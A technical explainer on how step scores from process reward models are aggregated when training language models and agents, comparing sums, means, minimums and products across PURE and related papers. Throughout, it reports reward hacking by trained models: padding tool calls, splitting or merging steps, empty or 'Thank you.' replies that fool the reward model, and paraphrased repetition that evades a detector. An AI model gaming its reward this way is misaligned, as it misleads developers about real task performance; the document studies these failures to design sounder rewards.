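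Even a bonus of 0.01 made the review tool the safe choice, because the productive tools could fail and bring negative rewards. The paper also attributes the problem to the lack of any penalty for drifting from the original model and the use of only two attempts per group. With two attempts, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, even if their rewards differ by only 0.01.

Capping the total bonus removes the incentive to keep adding steps forever, but it can also let a wasteful attempt score as well as an efficient one. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained agents on simulated office software. For one task, their reward gave 0.25 per tool call up to a maximum of 1, with no penalty for extra calls. A model not trained on this reward called the same tool nine times in one attempt and still received the maximum.

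Rewards for covering a list of required calls create a subtler incentive. The agent earns credit for each required call that appears somewhere in the episode, so additional calls are extra chances to match one. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, counter this with a penalty that starts only after a budget $B$:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = -\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ c - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n + \lceil \beta n \rceil$$

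Here $c$ is the number of calls the agent made and $n$ is the number the task requires, and the team set α and β to 0.5. An agent can therefore make six calls on a task that requires four before being penalized. The penalty is mild, since an agent that makes twelve calls on this task loses 0.075 after weighting, while matching one more of the four required calls gains 0.125, ignoring the reward's other terms.

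The team retrained Qwen3-4B with different versions of the penalty and tested it on three tool-use benchmarks.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty from the first extra call (β = 0) | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the three benchmarks, a penalty with no slack hurt performance more than removing the penalty did, probably because agents sometimes need calls that are not on the required list, such as looking up a record before changing it. The paper does not report call counts for these versions, so it is unclear how much of the drop without a penalty came from padding.

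*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports call counts for an agent that answers questions about images. The agent can make up to ten calls to crop images or search for images and text. Each training question comes with a list of the evidence needed to answer it. The full process reward gives credit for aiming a call at a needed piece of evidence (goal alignment) and for extracting that evidence from the result. It penalizes calls that match no goal or repeat one. In one version, the team kept only the goal-alignment part of the process reward, along with the rewards for a correct answer and valid format.

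| Reward | Search accuracy (%) | Visual accuracy (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full process reward | 59.44 | 83.36 | 1.55 |
| Goal alignment only | 34.58 | 83.37 | 5.36 |
| Answer reward only | 58.02 | 85.12 | 3.11 |

With goal alignment alone, the agent made more than three times as many calls and lost about 25 points of search accuracy. The process reward rose to about 1.6 during training, while the answer reward collapsed after roughly 100 steps. In one case, the agent found a video game's release date with its first search and then searched for it eight more times. The agent trained with the full reward searched once. Both answered correctly, so an outcome reward alone would have given them the same score.

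The goal-alignment result comes from the final checkpoint, after the collapse, so it shows how far training can go wrong rather than a typical difference. The answer-only version also differed in its training data, using about half as many examples from a different pool. The goal-alignment version removed two parts of the reward at once, the reward for extracting evidence and the penalty for repetition. However, another version that kept the evidence reward but dropped the repetition penalty did not collapse. In a sample of its attempts, 13.5% of calls were redundant, compared with 1.0% under the full reward. This suggests that rewarding extracted evidence prevented the collapse, while the penalty removed most of the remaining redundant calls.

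The repetition penalty is small enough that an agent can still benefit from retrying a failed search. Extracting a needed fact adds 0.7 to the score and repeating a goal subtracts 0.1, so a retry raises the expected score if its chance of success is above one in seven.

In a separate experiment with image tools, *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found very high call rates and many redundant actions when tool calls earned reward whether or not they were useful.

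Like Clip, some other methods avoid positive step rewards. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a model to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and only subtracts reward for those that were not. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives a call −1 if its rules detect a repeated or empty command, and 0 otherwise. It adds this penalty to stop agents from gaming its other process rewards, which partly rely on a language model's judgement. Without the penalty, an agent that is required to attempt a fix repeatedly could meet the requirement by running the same test command several times.

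Penalties can also go too far, because the easiest way to avoid a bad call is to make fewer calls. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, compared three rewards on tasks made up of smaller sub-tasks. When they rewarded only the share of sub-tasks completed, the number of turns exploded until training collapsed. When they rewarded only the number of completed sub-tasks per call, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training also collapsed later on. Training stayed stable with the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

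$$\frac{2\hat{n}}{n + c}$$

where $\hat{n}$ is the number of completed sub-tasks, $n$ the number required and $c$ the number of calls. A useless call raises the denominator and lowers the reward. A further call is worth making only if its chance of completing another sub-task is greater than half the current reward. An agent that has completed three of four sub-tasks in three calls has a reward of 0.86, so the next call needs a success chance above 43%.

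### What the mean repairs and what it leaves open

Dividing the summed scores by the number of steps removes the unlimited payment for length. The return becomes

$$G = R + \frac{\lambda}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

The process term cannot exceed λ, so any λ below 1 keeps every success above every failure. In the four episodes, C's reward falls from 6.4λ to 0.8λ, while A gets 1 + 0.8λ. Repeating a step whose score equals the episode's average no longer changes the reward.

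But a step that scores above the current mean still raises it. Episode B has a mean of 0.65 because its second step scored 0.2. Adding four steps that each score 0.95 would lift the mean to 0.80, level with A, and adding ten would lift it to 0.86, even though the weak step would be unchanged. Gao and colleagues saw a related problem in their padding test. When they divided the rewards by length, a solution padded with enough repetitions of its final sentence scored higher than the original.

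In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed this dilution while training a model on mathematics. One of their rewards gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps that a PRM marked as correct and 60% to the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps that were easy to get right. Training rewards rose steadily, but this version had the lowest test accuracy of the four reward designs they compared. Rewarding only the verdict did better, averaging 41.1% on three benchmarks.

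A model can also raise its average score by leaving out difficult steps. *FAPO* (2025) tested a reward based on the proportion of correct steps before the first detected error, again in mathematics. Accuracy improved early on but then stalled, because the model wrote down only the steps it was very confident about. It skipped the uncertain steps, which most needed checking.

Dividing by length can even reward the model for using fewer steps, depending on where in the calculation the division happens. In another of Rahman and colleagues' designs, each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps in its solution. A solution of ten correct steps earned 0.1 per step, for a total of 1, the same as a solution of one correct step. But the method normalised each step's reward against all the steps in the group before adding them up, which favoured the single large reward. The model learned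 to put its whole solution into one step.

This kind of merging is easy in mathematics because the model controls where each step ends. Tool calls set firmer boundaries between an agent's steps, although an agent with a command line can still put several commands into one call.

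## Does scoring an episode by its worst step prevent reward hacking?

Using the lowest step score as the reward doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it removes most of the incentive for padding, because adding steps, even good ones, can never raise the minimum. In the main experiments with this rule, models trained only on step scores still learned to exploit the process reward model (PRM). They did so later than models rewarded with the sum of their step scores, and by writing almost nothing instead of padding.

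Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Stop Summation*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and named it PURE, for Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning. They observed that developers often use the minimum score to choose among finished answers but train on the sum, so PURE trains on the minimum too. In a blog post two months before the paper, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) argued against using the product of the scores because it can't handle negative scores (two bad steps would multiply to a positive number) and shrinks towards zero when an answer has many steps.

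### The objective and the return

PURE maximises the expected value of the lowest step score:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(s_1, \dots, s_T)\right]$$

Each step also needs its own return. If $w$ is the position of the lowest score, PURE defines the return of step $t$ as

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t, \dots, s_T) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one therefore gets the worst step's score as its return, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one. Later steps get 0 because they can't change the minimum. Episode B has the scores 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Its second step is the worst, so its returns are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.

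Standard training code has no option for taking a minimum, so PURE rescales the scores before the code adds them up:

$$\tilde{s}_t = \frac{e^{-s_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{-s_j/\tau}} \cdot s_t$$

The fraction is a weight between 0 and 1. The weights of all the steps add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. The temperature τ controls how much larger that weight is than the others. As τ approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full score and the other scores drop to zero, so adding up the rescaled scores from step $t$ onward gives the return above. As τ grows, the weights even out and the total approaches the mean.

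With τ = 0.1, the value PURE uses, the rescaled scores of episode B are about 0.002, 0.199, 0.002 and 0.002, and ordinary code computes returns of 0.204, 0.202, 0.004 and 0.002. Because the method only approximates the minimum, adding ten steps scored 0.8 would still raise B's total slightly, from 0.204 to 0.219, whereas a plain sum would rise by 8.

But no temperature can separate tied scores. All eight steps in episode C score 0.8, so each gets an eighth of the weight, and the returns fall evenly from 0.8 at the first step to 0.1 at the last. The total is still the minimum score, but early steps get more credit than later ones of equal quality.

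### Why a bad step has to score below zero

In episode B, the worst step has a return of 0.2, while the two sound steps after it have returns of 0. If training subtracts the same baseline from each return, the worst step still scores 0.2 higher than the two sound steps, so the rule would favour the one step it should discourage.

PURE avoids this by using a different scale. According to the PRM's documentation, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, a step's score is the probability that it is correct minus the probability that it is incorrect. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a step that scores above 0 counts as correct. A step with a 0.8 probability of being correct scores 0.6, and a step with a 0.2 probability scores −0.6.

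| Step of episode B | Score from 0 to 1 | Return | Score from −1 to 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 (worst) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Now the worst step has a negative return and the later steps don't. The change of scale doesn't affect the choice among finished answers, but it can change whether training makes a step more or less likely.

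PURE's baseline makes the sign matter more. It averages the returns of all tokens in the other answers to the same problem, but divides by the maximum answer length of 8,192 tokens instead of their actual length. If the other answers average 800 tokens, with an average return of 0.3 per token, the baseline is about 0.03. On the 0-to-1 scale, B's worst step would then get an advantage of about +0.17, and the sound steps after it would get about −0.03.

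The signed scale solves the problem only for episodes with at least one negative score. Episode A's scores become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, so its returns are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Its weakest step still has a higher return than its good final step.

The scale also can't help when the PRM barely penalizes an error. In one example from the documentation, a four-step solution to a word problem about pink and white garden flamingos reaches 30 instead of 24. The second step miscounts the pink flamingos but scores 0.19 and passes as correct. The third step, which builds on the miscount, scores −0.06, and the wrong final answer scores 0.08. At τ = 0.1, the whole solution has a return of about −0.02 and the last step has a slightly positive one, so training would hardly discourage this wrong answer.

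### How credit falls within one answer

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two rules with a nine-step answer from training. The first three steps plan a solution and the other six carry it out. The table shows each step's return before any baseline is subtracted. The paper's example uses a temperature of τ = 1, and the last column uses 0.1, the team's setting in training.

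| Step | Part | PRM score | Sum | Minimum, τ = 1 | Minimum, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
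| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the sum, all three planning steps become more likely and all six solving steps become less likely, including the sound fourth step, because the errors after it lower its score. A model can therefore learn to plan without ever solving anything. Under the minimum, every step becomes less likely, as it would if the model were trained with an outcome reward and gave a wrong answer.

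At τ = 1, the first faulty step gets the largest penalty, which the paper presents as a strength of the method. At τ = 0.1, the first five steps all get −0.66, so the sound planning steps are penalized as much as the first error. Taking the minimum mainly protects the steps after the worst one from the penalty.

### The experiments

Cheng and colleagues built their PRM by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It was a good PRM for its time. Using it to choose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, with the softmax-weighted score, gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

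They then trained three base models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight answers per problem in each round. One version used only process rewards and another only verifiable rewards. A mixed version used process rewards on every problem and added a verifiable reward on a random tenth of them (about 800). The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

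| Base model | Before training | Process only | Verifiable only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Process rewards alone did about as well as verifiable rewards, without needing answers to the training problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper's table lists an average of 49.3 for process rewards alone, but the five scores actually average 48.3, which is closer to the result with verifiable rewards.

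The mixed run's five-point lead on that model comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The mixed run solved 33 of them, and the other two versions solved 24 each. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three versions average between 45.3 and 46.0. The smaller gains on the other two base models are spread over more benchmarks, so they are better evidence that mixing helps.

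With a plain sum, the process-only and mixed versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B both collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, their average accuracy was around 30%, well below the untrained model's. The versions that used the minimum remained stable for more than 200 steps.

However, the sum did not fail in every setting. The team's published training records, *Logs of PURE*, include a run with the sum in which all 8,000 problems had answers. That run was stable and reached 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum with the same number of answers. The minimum therefore had an advantage when most problems had no outcome check, but not when all of them did.

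That stable run also contrasts with Gao and colleagues' experiment, where summed step scores ruined a model even though every problem had a known answer. One likely reason is the scoring scale. Their PRM gave even empty steps a positive score, so adding them raised the total, whereas a poor filler step lowers the total when scores run from −1 to 1.

The logged comparisons are also noisy. Mixed runs with the minimum averaged 48.3 with 80 answers, 53.3 with 800 and 50.9 with 8,000. Another run used ten times as many problems, still with answers for a tenth of them, and averaged 49.4. Much of the variation comes from AMC23, where scores ranged from 65.0 to 82.5.

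Several choices in the design make the results hard to interpret. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the best scores, which can hide a later collapse. The process-only runs also used half the learning rate of the others. In a comparison of temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B, τ = 0.1 scored 45.6%, while 0.01 and 1 each scored 42.8%. The paper labels these as mixed runs, but the five benchmark scores for τ = 0.1 are identical to those it reports elsewhere for the process-only run, so one of the labels may be wrong.

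Cheng and colleagues also report that training with process rewards took about 30% as many steps as training with verifiable rewards to reach the same MATH accuracy. The time saving is probably smaller, because a PRM has to score every answer. In a separate setup, *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.8 seconds per training step with a PRM and 46.8 without one. At that ratio, 30% of the steps would take about half the time.

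### Three hacks and their causes

With process rewards alone, PURE's run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B broke down around training step 270. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in every process-only experiment and concluded that changes to the algorithm can delay reward hacking but not prevent it. They describe three ways models exploited the process reward model.

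**Thinking without solving.** When asked to add three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" but never calculated anything. The paper attributes this to adding up the step rewards, which rewards planning and penalises attempts at a solution, as in the nine-step example. Pan and colleagues write in their survey of reward modelling that PURE solves this problem.

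Scoring an episode by its worst step prevents only some reward hacking. It discourages a plan that leads to a detected error, but an answer that stops before the calculation still gets a high reward if the process reward model (PRM) scores each step highly. For example, seven planning steps that each score 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9.

The PRM treats a double line break as the end of a step. Some models stopped using double line breaks, so the whole solution counted as one step. One such solution gave the length of a triangle's median as √545 instead of 30.

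The cause was an earlier version of the baseline, which subtracted the average step reward of the other answers once for every step. If that average is 0.1, an answer whose lowest step reward is 0.6 gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it has one step, but 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 if it has eight. In the logs, training with this baseline converged to one step per answer. The team replaced it with the token-based baseline described above, which doesn't depend on how the answer divides into steps.

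**Empty or irrelevant replies** were the most common hack in the process-only runs. Models replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and is harmless as an opening line. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows.

Scoring an episode by its worst step encourages this hack because each further step can lower the reward but never raise it. The safest reply is therefore a single step that the PRM is sure to accept. If the step scores are summed instead, a model that stops early gives up the positive scores it could still have earned.

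Cheng and colleagues' remedy was the mixed version, in which an empty reply to one of the 800 problems with answers earns no outcome reward. They also suggest a PRM that writes out an assessment before scoring, but did not test one.

### The collapse at step 365

Having known answers didn't always prevent training from collapsing. In another run on Qwen2.5-7B, the team kept the mixed rewards but doubled the process rewards. Training went well until step 361, then collapsed at step 365.

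Before step 361, wrong answers had been getting long and repetitive without harming training. At step 361, long, repetitive answers also began to pass the answer check. They then earned a positive outcome reward, so each update made repetition more likely. Neither signal detected the problem, because the answer check covers only the final answer and the PRM's training data contained no endless repetition. Taking the minimum step score didn't help either, because repeating an acceptable line doesn't change the lowest score.

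The team tried giving these answers an outcome reward of 0. They detected repetition by looking for identical stretches of text within an answer. The model switched to repeating itself in slightly different words, which the detector missed, and training still collapsed.

### What other teams found

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* comes closest to replicating PURE. It used PURE's code and the same three base models, with three random seeds per setting, to compare two PRMs. One was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The other was trained on the same solutions, but with a language model's estimates of where the first error was in place of the human labels. The table shows when hacking appeared during 532 steps of training with only process rewards.

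| Model in training | PRM with human labels | PRM without human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Within 50 steps | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred steps | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Around step 30 | Around step 100 |

With the human-labelled PRM, all three models ended up writing empty or extremely short replies. PURE recommends adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems, but this remedy did not prevent the hacking in any of the models, and in the smallest one, hacking began earlier. The runs don't copy PURE exactly, because the PRM came from a different, 14-billion-parameter model and the process-only runs used twice PURE's learning rate. Still, they show that the remedy depends on conditions the original paper did not identify.

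The PRM without human labels did better. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with it led to an average accuracy across three benchmarks about four points higher than training with verifiable rewards. This is evidence against Cheng and colleagues' claim that hacking is inevitable with a PRM alone, at least for training runs of this length.

This PRM did fail on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, the model split the equation into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3 but solved neither. The PRM scored this reply 0.99. Because the worst step sets the score, finishing the solution could have lowered it but not raised it.

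To check whether the difference came from the labels or the training method, the team trained a third PRM the same way as the human-labelled one, but on labels produced by the second PRM. Qwen2.5-7B again learned to exploit it, this time by writing a complete solution as one long step. The labels therefore seem to affect which hack appears, even when the aggregation rule stays the same.

Ding and colleagues compared PURE with adding the mean step score to the outcome reward, again in mathematics. They reported these accuracies on 500 MATH problems.

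| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Outcome + mean step score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO with their own method, PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |

PURE's lead over training on the mean amounts to one problem for the smaller model and two for the larger. The gap was wider when the larger model had many attempts at each problem. The team measured how often at least one attempt was correct and averaged the results for 8 to 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, PURE reached 57.3%, GRPO 53.3% and training on the mean 38.0%. On AMC 2023, PURE reached 92.0% and the other two 84.0%. This suggests that training on the mean narrowed the range of solutions the model could find, although the problem sets are small.

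They object that PURE's minimum discards most of the PRM's scores, especially the high ones. PRPO keeps a separate score for each part of a solution and shifts all of them up or down according to the outcome. In this table, PRPO beats PURE by at most three problems out of 500, so the discarded information made little measurable difference here.

### The worst step of an agent's episode

All of these experiments used written mathematics. In his survey of credit assignment, Zhang places PURE among the methods for reasoning. The methods he describes for agents assign credit in other ways, such as with a critic that predicts the value of each turn. We therefore have to judge how well scoring by the worst step works for agents mostly from the rule itself.

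The four example episodes show what an outcome reward would have to correct. The table uses scores from −1 to 1 and leaves out the small process baseline. As in PURE, the last column adds each episode's outcome minus the average outcome of the other three.

| Episode | Result | Process return of each step | With the outcome added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 0.20, 0.20, 0 | 0.87, 0.87, 0.67 |
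| B | Success | −0.60, −0.60, 0, 0 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.67, 0.67 |
| C | Failure | From 0.60 down to 0.08 | From −0.07 down to −0.59 |
| D | Failure | −0.60, −0.60, −0.60 | −1.27, −1.27, −1.27 |

With process rewards alone, the failed episode C gets the strongest encouragement of the four, and the successful episode B gets none. Adding the outcome reward corrects the signs, but it discourages C's first step only slightly. In PURE's mixed setup, nine out of ten tasks have no answer to check, so on those tasks an agent would learn to repeat episodes like C.

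Taking the minimum also gives an agent no credit for recovering from a mistake. If a coding agent breaks a test with its second action and repairs it with its third, the third action has a return of zero, and the bad edit still sets the reward for the whole episode.

Scoring an episode by its worst step also penalises useful work done before the mistake, as an outcome reward does. *TRACE* (2026), which studies agents that search for information over many tool calls, notes that a failed episode may contain many actions that brought the agent closer to its goal. If an agent works well for 40 turns and then makes a serious error, PURE gives all 41 turns the same negative return.

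Tool calls make one of the hacks harder, because an agent can't merge its steps just by leaving out line breaks. Stopping early remains easy. If an agent opens the file named in a bug report and then quits, its only step is a sensible one, so its minimum score is high. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that developed a habit closer to thinking without solving. The agent was trained on the outcome plus a process reward of fixed weight, and late in training it kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

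## Can a learner optimise a minimum or a product?

A learner can optimise a minimum or a product of step scores. Methods that score whole episodes, such as GRPO, can maximise any function of the step scores without modification. A learned critic is harder to use because its usual training rule assumes that rewards are summed. An exact construction converts a minimum, product or mean into a sum, but it requires the agent's state to include a summary of the scores so far.

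### Why standard methods assume a sum

A critic usually learns from its own prediction one step later, as *Start Classifying* (2026) describes for language models. The rule behind this is the Bellman equation. With $x_t$ for the state and $s_t$ for the step's score, it reads

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[s_t + V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t]$$

The value of a state is the expected score of the current step plus the expected value of what follows. This split works because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations.

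It is tempting to replace the plus sign with a minimum, but for a fixed number $c$ and a random quantity $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(c, X)] \le \min(c, \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Suppose a coding agent's present step scores 0.6, and the agent can make either a risky edit or a cautious one next. After the risky edit, the lowest later score is 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, which averages 0.6. After the cautious edit, the lowest later score is always 0.5. The modified equation gives min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 for the risky edit and min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5 for the cautious one, so it ranks the risky edit higher. But the cautious edit is better, because the episode's actual minimum after the risky edit is 0.6 or 0.3 with equal probability, which averages only 0.45.

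A maximum has the opposite error. In an example from *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), an agent first receives a reward of 6. It then receives either 12 or 0 under one policy, or either 9 or 7 under another, with equal odds. The expected maxima are 9 and 8, but the modified equation gives 6 and 8, which puts the policies in the wrong order. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed an equation of this kind, and later work showed that it is reliable only when nothing is random. That condition rarely holds for language models, because they sample their words.

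The product is an exception. A fixed factor passes through an expectation unchanged, so the critic could learn from

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[s_t \cdot V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t]$$

Standard code would still need a new training target. Earlier step scores also affect which action is best once a developer adds an outcome reward. If the product so far is 0.9, a step that scores 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the total reward by 0.45λ, where λ is the process weight. If the product so far is 0.1, the same step lowers it by only 0.05λ, so the agent should give more weight to the outcome.

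### Paying each step for the change it makes

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, keep the standard learner and change what it receives. If $f_t$ is the aggregate of the first $t$ scores, step $t$ earns

$$r_t = f_t - f_{t-1}$$

These rewards sum to the final aggregate because the intermediate terms cancel. Predicting the next reward also requires the current aggregate, so the state has to include a summary of past scores.

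| Rule | Summary in the state | Payment for a step with score $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Lowest score so far, $m$ | $\min(0,\ s - m)$; the first step earns its own score |
| Product | Product so far, $p$, starting at 1 | $ps - p$ |
| Mean | Sum so far, $S$, and number of steps, $n$ | $\frac{S+s}{n+1} - \frac{S}{n}$; the first step earns its own score |

The rewards for a product add up to the product minus 1, and subtracting a constant does not change which behaviour is best. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected totals match for every policy, not just the best one. Existing guarantees for standard learners therefore still apply.

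Episode B has the scores 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which lead to these payments:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Product | −0.2 | −0.64 | −0.032 | −0.026 | −0.898 |
| Mean | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Under the minimum, the reward-to-go is 0.2, −0.6, 0 and 0. PURE's returns on the same scale were 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, which favoured the worst step. The construction avoids this without negative scores because it compares the worst step's score with the lowest score before it rather than with zero.

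It does not make the minimum a better goal, though, and the failed episode C still ranks first.

### When the right action depends on past scores

A two-step example from the same paper shows why the state must include the summary. The goal is to maximise the expected minimum of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. For the second, the agent can choose a safe action that always gives 0, or a risky one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

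| First reward | Expected minimum, safe action | Expected minimum, risky action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 | Risky |
| −1 | −1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1 | Safe |

After a first reward of −1, no second reward can raise the minimum, so the risky action can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Choosing correctly in both cases gives an average of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.15.

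An agent that can't see the first reward has to act the same way in both cases. It averages −0.5 if it always plays safe and −0.2 if it always takes the risk. Nägele and colleagues report that an earlier method ends up with −0.5, and they attribute this to the missing memory. But memory accounts for only the gap between −0.2 and −0.15. The rest of the shortfall seems to come from the earlier method treating the end of the episode as a further reward of 0, which hides the benefit of receiving 1.

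In the paper's experiments, the construction often helped. One task was a simulated spacecraft landing with a penalty for the highest speed reached. Over five random seeds, PPO with the construction consistently found better trade-offs between speed and landing reward than PPO with a penalty on summed squared speeds. In another task, agents simplified diagrams of quantum processes, and the goal was the simplest diagram found at any point. PPO with the usual summed reward needed about twice as many training steps as PPO with the construction to reach the best performance.

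However, early learning was slow on optimisation problems with many hundreds of steps, possibly because almost every step received zero reward. Training on a minimum could have the same problem, since every step after the worst one receives zero reward.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) identifies another consequence in route planning, where the goal is to minimise the worst single cost along a route. Once a vehicle has passed the worst point, driving in circles doesn't increase that cost, so an optimal plan may never reach its destination. The paper's method limits the number of steps, and can use a summed cost to choose between routes that tie on the worst one. Harmless extra steps likewise don't reduce the reward of an agent trained on the minimum.

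### Which functions can a learner compute recursively?

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the Bellman equation without changing the rewards or the state. The method covers any function that a program can compute one reward at a time with a fixed amount of memory. Such a function consists of an initial value, an update that incorporates each reward, and a final calculation.

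| Function | Initial value | Update with reward $r$ | Final calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | $r +$ sum | None |
| Minimum | ∞ | $\min(r,$ minimum$)$ | None |
| Mean | Length 0, sum 0 | Length + 1, sum + $r$ | Sum ÷ length |

The product fits the same pattern, with an initial value of 1 and multiplication as the update. Variance also fits, but the median does not, because computing it exactly requires the whole list.

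The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. For the mean of episode B, the pair of length and sum goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8), (2, 1.6), (3, 1.8) and finally (4, 2.6), which gives 0.65. If $\tau(x)$ is the statistic from state $x$ onward and ▷ is the update, the generalised Bellman equation is

$$\tau(x_t) = r_t \triangleright \tau(x_{t+1})$$

with the initial value at the end of an episode. The critic learns to predict $\tau$, and the final calculation turns it into a value.

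This equation is exact when nothing is random. When outcomes are random, the learner has to track the statistic's whole probability distribution, because the expected minimum differs from the minimum of the expectations. Tang and colleagues argue that both quantities can be useful goals and leave most of the random case to future work. Even knowing the distribution exactly would not solve the two-step example, because the agent would still not know its first reward when choosing the second action.

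In their experiments, the choice of function strongly affected behaviour. In a version of the spacecraft landing task with continuous controls, training on the sum produced balanced landings. Training on the maximum led to aggressive thrusting and a higher risk of crashing, while training on the minimum led to a cautious descent. When they subtracted the variance of the rewards from the sum, the lander stayed in the air, because the large reward for landing and the large penalty for crashing would both have raised the variance.

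They also trained agents to invest in stock sectors so as to maximise the Sharpe ratio (the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns). Their method achieved a ratio of 1.12 on later market data, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method. The standard deviations across five seeds were 0.92 and 0.79, so this is weak evidence that either method is better.

### Turning a product into a sum

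Logarithms offer a simpler route for the product:

$$\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log s_t$$

A standard learner can maximise the right-hand side without extra memory. The reward for each step is the logarithm of its score, which is 0 for a perfect step and negative for any other. For episode B, the rewards are −0.22, −1.61, −0.22 and −0.22.

The logarithm magnifies differences near zero. Lowering a score from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the product by at most 0.009, but it reduces the product's logarithm by 2.3, as much as lowering a score from 1 to 0.1. There is little reason to expect a PRM to distinguish 0.01 from 0.001 accurately, so noise in its lowest scores can dominate the update. A score of exactly 0 gives a reward of minus infinity.

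Developers can set a floor on the scores, but the penalties remain large. With a floor of 0.01 and episodes of up to 50 steps, the process term can reach −230. The process weight would then have to stay below about 0.004 to guarantee that every success outranks every failure.

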